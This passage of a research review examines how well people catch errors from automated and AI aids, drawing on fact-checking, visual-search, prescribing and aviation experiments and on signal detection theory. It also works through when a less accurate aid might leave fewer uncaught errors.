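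In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%. Part of this difference could be because the AI tended to be more confident about statements that people also found slightly easier. The second stage, with 2,000 new participants, addressed this. Each person saw the AI's probability for some statements, and for others knew only what share of all the statements were true. The table shows how seeing the AI's probability changed their behaviour, with standard errors in brackets.

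| Change when people saw the AI's probability | Below 25% | 25% to 75% | Above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of outside sources, in points | −7.4 (1.9) | −2.9 (0.8) | −10.6 (0.9) |
| Seconds per statement | −4.4 (1.7) | −1.0 (0.8) | −7.0 (0.8) |
| Accuracy of people's own information, in points | −2.7 (1.3) | +0.2 (0.4) | −0.3 (0.4) |

People cut their effort most when the AI was confident, as the checking rule predicts, but they did not cut it by much. Across all statements, they used outside sources for 63% of their answers when they saw the AI's probability and 69% when they did not. If they had cared only about the bonus, they would probably have searched far less on statements that the AI rated at 95% or more. Many may have wanted to know the answer for its own sake, or felt that searching was part of the job.

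The last row of the table is an estimate of how often people would have been right relying only on what they knew or had found out themselves. Agarwal and colleagues calculated it with a statistical model, so it is less direct than the measures of effort. It suggests that the lost effort did little harm, except perhaps on statements that the AI rated as probably false.

Participants put less effort into cases where the AI was confident, but they still disagreed with it too often. In one version of the second stage, they saw only one of three probabilities, each an average for a group of statements. When they saw 81%, they answered correctly 78% of the time, although always answering "true" would have been right 81% of the time. Moehring told Peter Krass in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (2025) that people sometimes overrode the AI even when it gave a 95% chance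 that a statement was true. People's own judgment was more useful on uncertain statements. In the first stage, when the AI's probability was 50%, they were right about 62% of the time, while following the AI would have been right about half the time.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the unnecessary disagreements mainly to people's overconfidence in their own information. They estimate that correcting this bias would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's underestimation of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. This makes it harder to infer how much people check from how much they rely on the AI, because a person can spend little time on a case, learn almost nothing about it and still overrule the AI.

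Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment offers little support for the U-shape in Dell'Acqua's model, in which lost effort can outweigh better advice. People were right 72.3% of the time when they saw the AI's probability for each statement and 68.9% of the time when they did not. They did make less effort, but the drop was too small to cancel the benefit of more precise information. The results may differ from the recruiters' partly because everyone in the fact-checking experiment dealt with the AI's full range of confidence. The AI's general reputation stayed the same, so people had no reason to become less careful with all of its outputs at once.

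In the 2026 update, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how people would do with a much better AI. GPT-5.6 Sol, with internet access, classified 86.4% of a sample of the same statements correctly, compared with 73.3% for GPT-4o. They predict that people who saw its probabilities and made every decision themselves would be right 83.0% of the time, less often than the AI alone. If people decided only the 13.9% of statements about which the AI was least certain, accuracy would be 86.7%, barely better than with no human involvement. When the researchers examined 20 of the AI's apparent errors, they found that 12 involved a wrong or ambiguous answer in the database.

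These predictions assume that people would respond to a 90% rating from the new AI as they did to a 90% rating from GPT-4o. No participant used the new AI, and people who knew it was right far more often might search less, even on statements it rated as uncertain. They would then lose some of the advantage they had over GPT-4o on those statements.

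## Why rare errors are missed even by people who look

To catch a wrong label, Ben has to open the invoice, look at the line that reveals the mistake, and recognise that something is wrong. If he opens 90% of the invoices his program mislabels, looks at the right line in 80% of those, and recognises the problem in 70% of the cases where he looks, he catches only about half of the errors. The effort checking takes mainly affects the first step. The rarity of errors can affect all three, so Ben may catch a smaller share than Ana even if he works just as hard.

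### How strong a clue has to be

Psychologists use signal detection theory, the source of the d′ in the lunar lander experiment, to describe decisions based on uncertain evidence. Suppose checking an invoice gives Ana only an impression of how suspicious its label looks. Wrong labels look more suspicious on average, but some correct labels go with messy paperwork and some wrong ones with tidy paperwork, so the two groups overlap in how suspicious they look.

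We can model a reviewer's suspicion of a label as a score that averages 0 for correct labels and d′ for wrong ones. The scores in each group follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. d′ measures the reviewer's sensitivity. At d′ = 0, wrong labels look the same as correct ones, and at d′ = 3 the two curves overlap little. In this example, Ana and Ben both have a d′ of 1.5.

Reviewers also need a decision threshold, which is how suspicious a label must look before they change it. A lower threshold catches more errors but causes more false corrections. Moving the threshold does not make reviewers better at telling wrong labels from correct ones.

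The best threshold depends on p, the error prevalence, or the share of labels that are wrong. It also depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a given level of suspicion is among wrong labels than among correct ones. If a missed error and a false correction cost the same, a reviewer should change a label whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right, which means when:

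likelihood ratio > (1 − p) / p

A quarter of Ana's labels are wrong, so she should change a label only when the evidence against it is more than three times as common among wrong labels as among correct ones. A tenth of Ben's labels are wrong, so he needs evidence that is more than nine times as common. Suppose each of them finds an invoice with a missing signature, and missing signatures are five times as common among wrong labels. Ana's label then has a 62.5% chance of being wrong, so she should change it, while Ben's has a 36% chance, so he should leave it alone.

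On the scale of suspicion, the best threshold is d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′, where ln is the natural logarithm. This gives the following results:

| | Ana (25% of labels wrong) | Ben (10% of labels wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio needed | 3 | 9 |
| Threshold on the scale | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Errors caught | 51% | 24% |
| Correct labels changed | 7% | 1% |

Ben's detection rate is less than half of Ana's, although he is just as skilled and examined every invoice as carefully. If he used her threshold, he would catch 51 errors in 1,000 labels instead of 24, but he would also change 62 correct labels instead of 12, adding more errors than he caught. With his own threshold, he finishes with fewer wrong labels than Ana.

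The size of the drop depends on how clearly errors stand out. When they are easy to see (a d′ of 3), the best reviewer catches 87% of them at 25% prevalence and 78% at 10%. When they are hard to see (a d′ of 1), the figures are 27% and 4%. Upgrading to a more accurate aid should therefore greatly reduce the share of subtle errors that people catch, with little effect on obvious ones.

The threshold also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. The required likelihood ratio is then (1 − p)/p times the harm of a false correction, divided by the harm of a missed error. If a missed error were three times as harmful as a false correction, Ben would need a ratio of only 3 and would catch 51% of errors, but Ana would need a ratio of only 1 and would catch 77%.

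The calculation assumes that reviewers know how common errors really are. In practice, they set their threshold by how accurate they believe the aid is, and that belief can be out of date after an upgrade.

### Rare targets in visual search

Psychologists who study visual search have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which they call the low-prevalence effect. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, describe an artificial baggage-screening task in which people looked for tools against a noisy background. Tools appeared in 1%, 10% or 50% of the images. People often missed the tools when they were rare, and missed a smaller share as the tools became more common.

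The effect also occurs among professionals. Only about 1% of medical X-ray screening cases involve a tumour. Expert mammographers in a working clinic missed many more tumours when tumours were rare than when they were common, in a study that Hadjipanayi and colleagues cite. Newly trained airport security officers missed rare threats in simulated screening. People in a driving simulator were slower to detect motorcycles or buses, whichever appeared less often. Hadjipanayi and colleagues also cite two studies, one on security screening, that cast some doubt on how general the effect is outside the laboratory.

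If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the theory predicts that the best observer with a d′ of 1.5 would catch 77% of targets at 50% prevalence but only about 1% at 1% prevalence. At an airport, though, missing a weapon is much worse than wrongly stopping a bag, which usually just leads to a hand search. If a miss were 99 times as bad as an unnecessary search, the best screener with the same d′ would catch 77% of weapons even at 1% prevalence. Screeners who demand stronger evidence just because weapons are rare are therefore using the wrong threshold for their job.

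Researchers have tried using rewards to make people miss fewer rare targets. Hadjipanayi and colleagues ran online experiments, each with 36 people, who memorised three targets and searched displays that contained at most one of them. When rarer targets earned more points towards a lottery, people found them faster and missed fewer than when all targets earned the same. But prevalence still affected performance more than reward did. In earlier studies with single targets, one team found that people weighed prevalence and value much as an ideal observer would, but two other teams obtained contradictory findings.

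### Ending the search early and failing to recognise the target

People may miss rare targets because they have a higher threshold or because they search less thoroughly. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reviews experiments that used eye tracking to separate two kinds of miss. In a failure of guidance, the searcher's eyes never land on the target. In a failure of decision, the eyes land on it but the searcher does not identify it.

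Time limits make people more likely to stop looking before they find a target, and airport screeners often spend only about six seconds on an image. According to Donnelly and colleagues, when people stop can depend on how long they have already spent and on their errors in earlier searches. This could make them stop sooner when targets are rare. Someone who declares every image safe after a quick glance will be wrong about one image in a hundred if 1% contain a target, but one in two if 50% do, so they get far less warning that they are going too fast when targets are rare.

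Rarity may also change where people look. Donnelly and colleagues describe an experiment in which people searched for targets of particular colours. They used colour to direct their eyes when most items in those colours were targets, but much less when many were harmless. Similarly, a reviewer could stop looking first at round sums, which sometimes indicate a faulty invoice, after learning that they are usually fine.

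Several experiments have tested which failure explains the low-prevalence effect. In one that Hadjipanayi and colleagues summarise, people missed fewer rare targets when they could correct their last response. This suggests that some misses come from answering "absent" too soon or from pressing the wrong key out of habit. But another team made early stopping impossible and wrong key presses very unlikely, and the effect remained. The team concluded that people probably looked at rare targets without perceiving them as targets.

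A third team tracked eye movements while targets appeared in 25%, 50% or 75% of displays. As targets became more common, people looked at them for longer and returned to them more often. An aid that is 75% accurate makes errors in 25% of cases, which matches the lowest level tested, so rarity has an effect even when targets are not extremely rare. However, people may linger on a target because they have recognised it, so longer looks do not prove that they searched more carefully.

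The low-prevalence effect thus seems to have more than one cause. Giving people more time should reduce hasty answers, and lowering their threshold for reporting a target should help those who see something suspicious but dismiss it. Neither will help much when someone looks directly at a target and mistakes it for something else.

### From hidden weapons to wrong advice

There are good reasons to expect rarity to have a similar effect when people supervise an aid. *Vigilance and Target Detection* repeats Parasuraman's 1986 point that although instruments may now do the detecting, people have the same problems of vigilance when those instruments malfunction. Rarity also affects detection in tasks without cluttered images. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, cite a sustained-attention experiment in which people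 had the simple task of responding to some signals and not to others. The detection rate rose strongly with the probability of a signal.

The analogy has limits. The baggage experiment compared prevalences as far apart as 1% and 50%, whereas accuracies of 90% and 75% mean error prevalences of 10% and 25%. A screener also looks for known kinds of object without being told the answer, while a reviewer has already seen the aid's answer and looks for any sign that it is wrong, which can differ greatly from one error to the next. In multiple-target experiments like those of Hadjipanayi and colleagues, each kind of target has its own prevalence. If most of the errors in Ana's labels involve duplicate invoices and a few involve forged ones, she may become good at spotting duplicates and still miss the forgeries, even though a quarter of her labels are wrong.

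Evidence from supervised aids can show whether people raise their threshold for calling something an error or look less closely. Both lead people to catch fewer errors, but only a higher threshold also reduces false corrections.

Some of the results fit a change in threshold. In the scratch-inspection experiment by Tan and colleagues, people whose aid had started at 90% accuracy reported fewer real declines in its accuracy than those whose aid had started at 75%, and far fewer declines that had not happened. This is only weak evidence about how people detect single errors.

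Other results fit a change in how carefully people check. In the mission-planning experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, people with the fuller display rejected fewer wrong plans from the 90% accurate aid than from the 65% accurate one, but the aid's accuracy made no significant difference to how they handled right advice. Vicente and Matute's warning about AI errors made people reject wrong advice more often without making them reject right advice more often. If the warning had only lowered their threshold for rejecting advice, signal detection theory implies that their rejections of right advice would have roughly doubled, from 6% to 13%. The warning probably led them to compare the samples with the advice more carefully.

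In Marquez and Ramirez's lunar lander experiment, pilots who met failures more often had higher sensitivity (d′), though the difference was barely significant. Their threshold for reporting a failure was no different. The worked example instead assumes equal sensitivity and different thresholds. It shows that rarity alone could halve the detection rate of a perfectly diligent reviewer, but these experiments suggest that real reviewers are also worse at telling errors from correct output when they expect few errors.

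### A single failure

Some experimenters have made failures as rare as possible by giving each person only one to find, and have then measured the share of people who catch it.

Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, used a flight simulation with tracking, fuel management and engine monitoring. One group did all three tasks at once, a second only monitored the engines, and a third did a simple vigilance task, watching for an occasional signal. People doing all three tasks were worse at detecting the single automation failure than at detecting engine malfunctions when they monitored the engines manually.

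Molloy and Parasuraman report that more people in the group with three flight tasks detected a failure when it occurred in the first ten minutes of a 30-minute session than in the last ten. The same was true of the simple vigilance task. People who only monitored the engines detected the failure equally well in both periods.

A rising threshold cannot easily explain this pattern. If people demanded more evidence the longer they went without a failure, those who only monitored the engines should have got worse too. They did not, and competition for attention explains why. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such experiments, also concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one. But people doing the simple vigilance task still got worse, even though they had no competing task.

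Mind wandering may help explain the difference. Studies reviewed by Gouraud and colleagues estimate that people spend between 24% and 60% of their time thinking about something unrelated to what they are doing, and link this to monotonous, easy or long tasks. Watching for one simple signal is all three, while a panel of engine gauges may be just demanding enough to hold attention for half an hour. Gouraud and colleagues also describe an experiment in which pilots flew a simulated approach to landing and answered questions about what they were thinking. Their minds wandered more at higher levels of automation, when they had no interaction with the system.

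Bailey and Scerbo (2007) extended the single-failure test over three sessions, in which participants flew a simulated aircraft manually while monitoring several displays for failures. Bailey's doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (2004), which Scerbo supervised, describes two experiments with a very similar design. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired people's monitoring, and their monitoring of highly reliable systems kept getting worse as they gained experience. People who reported trusting automation more, or using it more often, also monitored less well.

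Bailey found that people performed worst on the more demanding monitoring tasks, and that performance fell further with experience. This seems to contradict the idea that a demanding display holds people's attention. But Bailey's participants were also flying the aircraft by hand, so a harder monitoring task had to compete with flying for their attention, whereas Molloy and Parasuraman's engine-only group had nothing else to do.

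In another experiment, twenty people drove a normal car and an automated one in a simulator. At one point the automation failed, and drivers had to take over the speed control to avoid ending up 0.1 metres from the vehicle ahead. Only half did. The drivers were less alert during automated driving, by their own account and by physiological measures, so some may not have noticed the failure in time. But on average they rated the emergency as the riskiest part of the experiment. Some of those who failed to take over may therefore have seen the gap shrinking and expected the car to deal with it.

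Because each person experiences only one failure, chance strongly affects these results. If each of twenty drivers had a 50% chance of reacting, the share who reacted would usually fall between about 30% and 70%. A single failure also cannot show whether a person would have caught the next one, since the first is likely to make people more alert.

### Looking without seeing

People who open the evidence that contradicts an aid do not always act on it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) cites experiments in which some participants followed wrong advice even after looking at all the information they needed to reject it. Other researchers have called this "looking but not seeing".

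Lyell and colleagues tested how much alerts mislead people who prescribe medicines. They gave 120 Australian medical students, all in the last two years of their degree, nine imaginary patients each. Every patient's list of requested medicines included one that was clearly unsafe for that patient. The prescribing software gave no alerts for three of the patients and correctly warned about the unsafe medicine for another three. For the other three, it missed the unsafe medicine and warned about a safe one.

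| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in which students missed the unsafe medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Cases in which students left out the safe medicine used for comparison | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Wrong alerts made students much worse at finding the error than no alerts. The researchers had told them that the alerts were "highly accurate" but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check with a drug reference built into the software. In fact, the alerts were wrong in half of the cases that had them. Neither interruptions nor longer, more complicated cases made a significant difference.

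Signal detection theory shows how a prescriber could reasonably respond when a good aid raises no alarm. In the shorter cases, one of three medicines was unsafe. If an aid caught 90% of unsafe medicines and never raised a false alarm, a medicine it let through would have only about a 5% chance of being unsafe. A prescriber with only a vague suspicion should then need much stronger evidence to judge the medicine unsafe than without the aid.

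This does not excuse most of the misses in the experiment, because the errors were unambiguous and students could check the drug reference instead of relying on a vague suspicion. Most of the missed errors must therefore have come from students who either did not consult the reference or did not connect what they read there with the patient. The totals do not separate these two groups. Wrong alerts clearly had an effect, but looking at an error without recognizing it is only one possible reason for that effect.

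Students who had no alerts and knew that nobody was checking for them also missed half of the unsafe medicines. If people miss that many errors when they work alone, an aid's accuracy is not the only thing that limits how many of its errors they catch.

### Wrong advice after a perfect run

People should expect a correct answer most strongly from an aid that has never been wrong. In the process-control experiment in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, accuracy fell much more in the group whose aid first failed by giving a wrong diagnosis than in the group whose aid disappeared.

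The researchers attributed the harm from wrong advice to automation bias and the smaller harm from missing advice to complacency. Earlier comparisons of wrong and missing advice had also varied how much people expected an error. In this experiment the failure surprised both groups, so different expectations are unlikely to explain the result.

One explanation is that people set a higher decision threshold for rejecting advice they expect to be right. Suppose that after a run of perfect advice, they believe that only 1% of the aid's diagnoses are wrong. If their d′ is 1.5 and wrongly accepting a diagnosis is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, they should reject a diagnosis only when the likelihood ratio is above 99, and they would catch about 1% of the aid's errors. When the aid is unavailable, they have no diagnosis to accept or reject, so they have to work out the answer themselves. They may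 be out of practice, but nothing is steering them towards a particular mistake.

Research on road hazards shows a similar contrast. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, showed 46 young drivers short dashcam videos and asked whether the hazard was on the left or the right. In one part of the experiment, beeps warned of the hazard in 80 of 100 videos. In the 20 without a beep, drivers were no slower than in a separate set of videos that never had warnings, and they were still more than 90% accurate. But in earlier work that Song and Wolfe describe, a visual cue that pointed to the wrong place sharply reduced people's accuracy.

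Missing warnings can do much more harm than this. In Skitka's flight simulation, people with an aid missed far more of the events it failed to announce than people without one did. Song and Wolfe's drivers knew that every video contained a hazard and had nothing else to do, so a missing beep gave them no reason to stop looking. Skitka's participants were busy with a tracking task and had learned that the aid announced nearly everything, so to them silence meant there was probably nothing to find.

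## Whether a less accurate aid leaves fewer errors

If people catch a smaller share of an aid's errors when those errors are rare, a less accurate aid could leave fewer errors uncaught because its users are more alert. For any aid, the number of uncaught errors is the number it makes multiplied by the share its users miss. The less accurate aid therefore leaves fewer only if its users' higher detection rate more than offsets its additional errors.

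### How much more people have to catch

Call the detection rate d75 with a 75% accurate aid and d90 with a 90% accurate one. In 1,000 outputs, the first aid makes 250 errors and the second makes 100. The less accurate aid leaves fewer missed errors only if:

250 × (1 − d75) < 100 × (1 − d90)

Dividing both sides by 250 gives:

1 − d75 < 0.4 × (1 − d90)

The 75% aid therefore leaves fewer errors only if the share of its errors that people miss is less than 0.4 times the share they miss with the 90% aid. For example, if people catch 40% of the 90% aid's errors and miss 60%, they would have to miss less than 24% of the 75% aid's errors, and so catch more than 76%.

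| Errors caught with the 90% aid | Share to beat with the 75% aid | Missed errors per 1,000 outputs at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 100 |
| 20% | 68% | 80 |
| 40% | 76% | 60 |
| 60% | 84% | 40 |
| 80% | 92% | 20 |

The top row describes a 90% aid whose output nobody reviews. Even then, people have to catch more than 60% of the 75% aid's errors before the worse aid leaves fewer errors. In the original example Ana caught exactly 60%, so she missed as many errors as Ben would have if he had reviewed nothing.

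For other pairs of aids, the 0.4 becomes the better aid's error rate divided by the worse one's. This ratio is 0.5 for the 87.5% and 75% accurate aids in Pharmer and colleagues' ship-steering experiments. Students followed 68% of the better aid's wrong recommendations to turn and 57% of the worse one's, a ratio of 0.84, which is above the 0.5. Out of 1,000 recommendations to turn, they would have followed about 85 wrong ones from the better aid and 143 from the worse. At Banaras, the supervisors of the 50% accurate computer had a slightly higher detection rate than those of the 87.5% accurate one, but they let through about 27 of every 100 malfunctions instead of 7.

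The condition is easier to meet when people stop checking altogether, as they do in the model of when checking is worthwhile. In that example, checking stops being worthwhile above an accuracy of 85%. An 84% accurate program with every label checked leaves 32 errors in 1,000 labels, while an 86% accurate one with none checked leaves 140. A small upgrade that crosses this threshold could therefore more than quadruple the missed errors. A large upgrade is safer because it removes many more errors for the same change in behaviour.

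### Right outputs that people spoil

The final result also includes false corrections. If f75 and f90 are the shares of right outputs that people change, and each output has only two possible values, the wrong results per 1,000 outputs are:

- with the 75% aid: 250 × (1 − d75) + 750 × f75
- with the 90% aid: 100 × (1 − d90) + 900 × f90

Each additional percentage point of false corrections adds 7.5 wrong results with the 75% aid and 9 with the 90% aid, so enough false corrections could cancel the better aid's advantage. If Ana caught 60% of her program's errors, Ben caught 40% of his, and both changed the same share of correct labels, they would each have 300 wrong invoices when that share reached about 27%. Both would have had fewer wrong invoices if they had left every label alone.

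Reviewers of the less accurate aid are likely to make more false corrections, though, because they have better reason to suspect any output. The signal detection example shows how this affects the total when Ana and Ben have the same sensitivity (a d′ of 1.5) and each uses the best decision threshold for their program. In the middle column of this table, Ana has a higher sensitivity.

| Per 1,000 labels | Ana, d′ = 1.5 | Ana, d′ = 2.5 | Ben, d′ = 1.5 |
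|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 51% | 79% | 24% |
| Missed errors | 123 | 52 | 76 |
| False corrections | 52 | 34 | 12 |
| Wrong final results | 175 | 86 | 88 |

If Ana and Ben are equally sensitive, Ana catches a larger share of errors but still misses more of them than Ben and ends up with twice as many wrong invoices. In this model, the more accurate aid always gives the better final result if both aids are right more than half the time and the reviewers are equally sensitive. Ana would match Ben's final result only if her aid's errors raised her sensitivity from 1.5 to about 2.5, perhaps by making her read each invoice much more closely.

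A high detection rate can also do little to improve decisions. By the estimate given earlier, Dell'Acqua's recruiters caught nearly all of the 75% AI's errors and about half of the 85% AI's, so they missed far fewer errors with the 75% AI. But they rejected so much of its correct advice that their decisions were right only about one percentage point more often than with the 85% AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

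### When an aid is worse than no aid

An aid can be so inaccurate that people do better without it. In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated how accurate an aid must be to help. They collected 35 comparisons of performance with and without an aid from 16 studies. They scored each comparison 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if significantly worse and 0 if there was no significant difference, with a few scores of 2 or −2 where a study tested several levels of accuracy. A straight line fitted to these scores crossed zero at an accuracy of 70%.

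*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a paper on cockpit warnings, puts the accuracy below which an aid is worse than no aid at about 75%. In principle, people could ignore a bad aid and do no worse than they would without it, but the paper notes that they may keep depending on it even when they would do better to disregard its advice.

The 70% figure is less certain than its frequent use as a rule of thumb suggests. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, give its 95% confidence interval as 63% to 77%. They repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to put on controllers' main displays. They dropped some of the original studies, including the 1993 cockpit experiment, because these had no suitable comparison with unaided work.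 They also replaced the scores with effect sizes, which measure how much the aid changed performance, in standard deviations.

Their line crossed zero at 65% accuracy, close to the earlier figure, but the 95% interval ran from 39% to 72%. Accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in how much the aids helped. All nine comparisons in which people did worse with an aid came from two studies that one research group ran using very similar simulated flying tasks. Without those two studies, the data would contain no crossover point.

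An aid above the crossover is better than no aid, but it may still be much worse than a more accurate one. Rein and colleagues' line implies a benefit of about 0.7 standard deviations at 75% accuracy and 1.8 at 90%. Six of the studies in their data tested two accuracy levels on the same task, so comparing the levels within each study depends less on differences between laboratories. Where a study reported several measures, the table shows the average.

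| Task | Less accurate aid | Benefit over no aid | More accurate aid | Benefit over no aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating an uncrewed aircraft | 64% | −0.6 | 80% | −0.2 |
| Air traffic control | 67% | 0.1 | 75% | 0.5 |
| Driving | 71% | 1.1 | 96% | 1.7 |
| Combat identification | 75% | 0.8 | 88% | 1.6 |
| Visual search | 75% | 1.4 | 95% | 6.1 |
| Simple signal detection | 95% | 0.5 | 98% | 0.8 |

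People did better with the more accurate aid in all six comparisons, including the three that compared an aid of about 75% accuracy with a more accurate one. Some of the differences could be due to chance. The aids also differed in more than accuracy. The 71% driving aid gave a false alarm in almost half of the safe situations, while the 96% aid gave none. Some of the results concern speed or a second task rather than errors. Even so, six results in the same direction are considerable evidence that a more accurate aid usually leads to a better final result, regardless of how the detection rate changes.

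### What people do when they see an aid fail

Choosing a worse aid to keep people alert assumes that they respond to its errors by checking more. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a doctoral dissertation that includes a meta-analysis of how people respond to alarms, provides some support for this. People looked at other evidence more often when the aid performed worse. They obeyed alarms without looking at other evidence more often when the alarms were more often right, and they left silence unchecked more often when it was a better sign that nothing was wrong.

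That extra checking can take attention away from other tasks. In Schuler's own experiments, participants used an aid to look for threats in images while keeping a moving symbol on target. They learned to accept some loss of accuracy in finding threats so that they could give the tracking task more attention. If both tasks matter, a person who misses more of the aid's errors may still do better overall.

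People who see an aid fail can also just use it less. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showing 577 adults in the United States ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. The tool failed once, three times or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then stated the most they would pay to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents whenever it succeeded. Each time, the computer drew a random price and sold them the use of the tool only if their bid was at least that high, which gave them a reason to bid what they thought a try was worth.

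| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Bid that matches the observed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The figures in the last column are for a participant who expects the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate and doesn't mind risk. Bids fell as failures increased, but much less than the success rate did, and participants undervalued the best tool most. Participants had to write their own prompts in the second stage, so some may have doubted themselves rather than the tool. Failures on simple diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than failures on complex ones (23 cents against 25). Anthis and colleagues had expected the simple failures to put people off more, since someone who sees a tool fail at an easy task might wonder what else it gets wrong.

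The experiment measured how much people wanted to use the tool, so it cannot show how many errors they would have caught. But it does show a problem that detection rates don't capture. A reviewer who stops using an aid accepts none of its errors and makes his own instead. Abandoning the aid leaves fewer errors only if he is more accurate than the aid on those cases.

Rejecting correct advice can be as serious as accepting wrong advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it.

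Their own experiment tested whether military education makes people better at telling when to accept advice. They compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. With answers from before and after the advice, researchers can record both when people give up a right answer because of wrong advice and when they keep a wrong answer despite right advice.

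Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than the public's. This suggests that people can become less credulous without becoming more dismissive, which a less accurate aid would not necessarily achieve. But the evidence that the cadets' education made the difference is limited, and the researchers say they cannot prove that it did. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, and people who choose a military academy may differ from their peers before they arrive.

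### A bad adviser whose quality is hidden

Errors can make people more careful only if people know about them. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when people don't know. Participants read transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. They earned money for identifying the honest contestant. After a first round of guesses, they saw an AI's guess for each transcript and could switch to it.

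The guesses came from GPT-4, which had picked the right contestant in 56% of 132 transcripts. The researchers mixed transcripts it had judged correctly and incorrectly to create advisers that were right on one, two or three out of five. Only some participants knew their adviser's accuracy.

| Adviser's accuracy | Accuracy hidden | Accuracy disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Final guesses worse than people's own | No such loss |
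| 40% | Slightly worse, not significant | No improvement |
| 60% | Better than people's own | Better than people's own |

With three contestants, a random guess is right a third of the time. The 20% adviser's choice was therefore the least likely of the three to be right, and an informed participant had no reason to switch to it. Participants who didn't know the adviser's accuracy switched too often because they expected the AI to be much better than it was. Disclosing the accuracy stopped the worst adviser from making people's guesses worse but didn't make it useful, and only the best adviser improved their guesses.

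The advisers are hard to compare because each came with a different set of transcripts. People did worse than chance on the 20% adviser's set even before they saw its advice, so those transcripts were probably misleading for people and AI alike. The comparison between hidden and disclosed accuracy avoids this problem because both groups read the same transcripts. Its result contradicts the idea that people automatically watch a poor aid more closely. They may follow it as readily as a good one until they learn how poor it is, and they had little chance to learn that in this experiment because they made only five guesses.

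### What people add where an AI is wrong

The break-even condition requires people to catch most of the less accurate aid's errors. Three experiments with modern AI systems give some evidence on whether people can. They show how much human judgement improves the results of an AI at one level of accuracy, and where it does not improve them. None of them varied the AI's accuracy, so they cannot show that people catch a smaller share of a better AI's errors.

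Agarwal and Moehring, who ran the fact-checking experiment described earlier, had previously studied radiologists with two colleagues. In their 2023 paper, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, they reported that showing radiologists an AI's predictions did not consistently improve their diagnoses. The predictions helped when the AI was confident but did harm when it was uncertain. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same X-ray. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it would usually be better to assign each case to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone.

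Researchers at Google DeepMind tested that kind of division of labour on a different task, checking whether sentences were factually accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), an AI checker rated 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model and reported its confidence in each rating. When its confidence was 62% or less, the researchers replaced its rating with the majority verdict of several people recruited online.

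| Who decided | Correct | Wrong per 1,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% | 249 |
| A majority of several people | 80.6% | 194 |
| The AI checker | 87.7% | 123 |
| The AI, with people deciding doubtful cases | 89.3% | 107 |
| The same, with people shown search results and evidence | 91.3% | 87 |

The AI was less certain about 280 of the sentences. On those it was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time, which is why handing them over helped. (The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new ones.)

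The AI made about 236 errors. Roughly 111 were among the 280 doubtful sentences, and the other 125 were in sentences that no person reviewed. People could have caught at most 47% of the AI's errors, yet the final result was better than if they had judged every sentence themselves. They judged only the doubtful sentences, where they were more accurate than the AI, and could not overturn its confident correct answers on the rest.

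People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation. Search results and quotations alone helped them when the AI was right and didn't mislead them when it was wrong. But Jain and colleagues found that this benefit disappeared as people gained practice, and that the more directive kinds of help then made them less accurate.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a May 2026 follow-up by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, found much smaller gains. The researchers gave more than 420 people questions on specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception by AI systems. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly, while the majority answer from people was correct on 49.9%. Using the model's and people's confidence to choose between their answers raised accuracy only to 69.3%.

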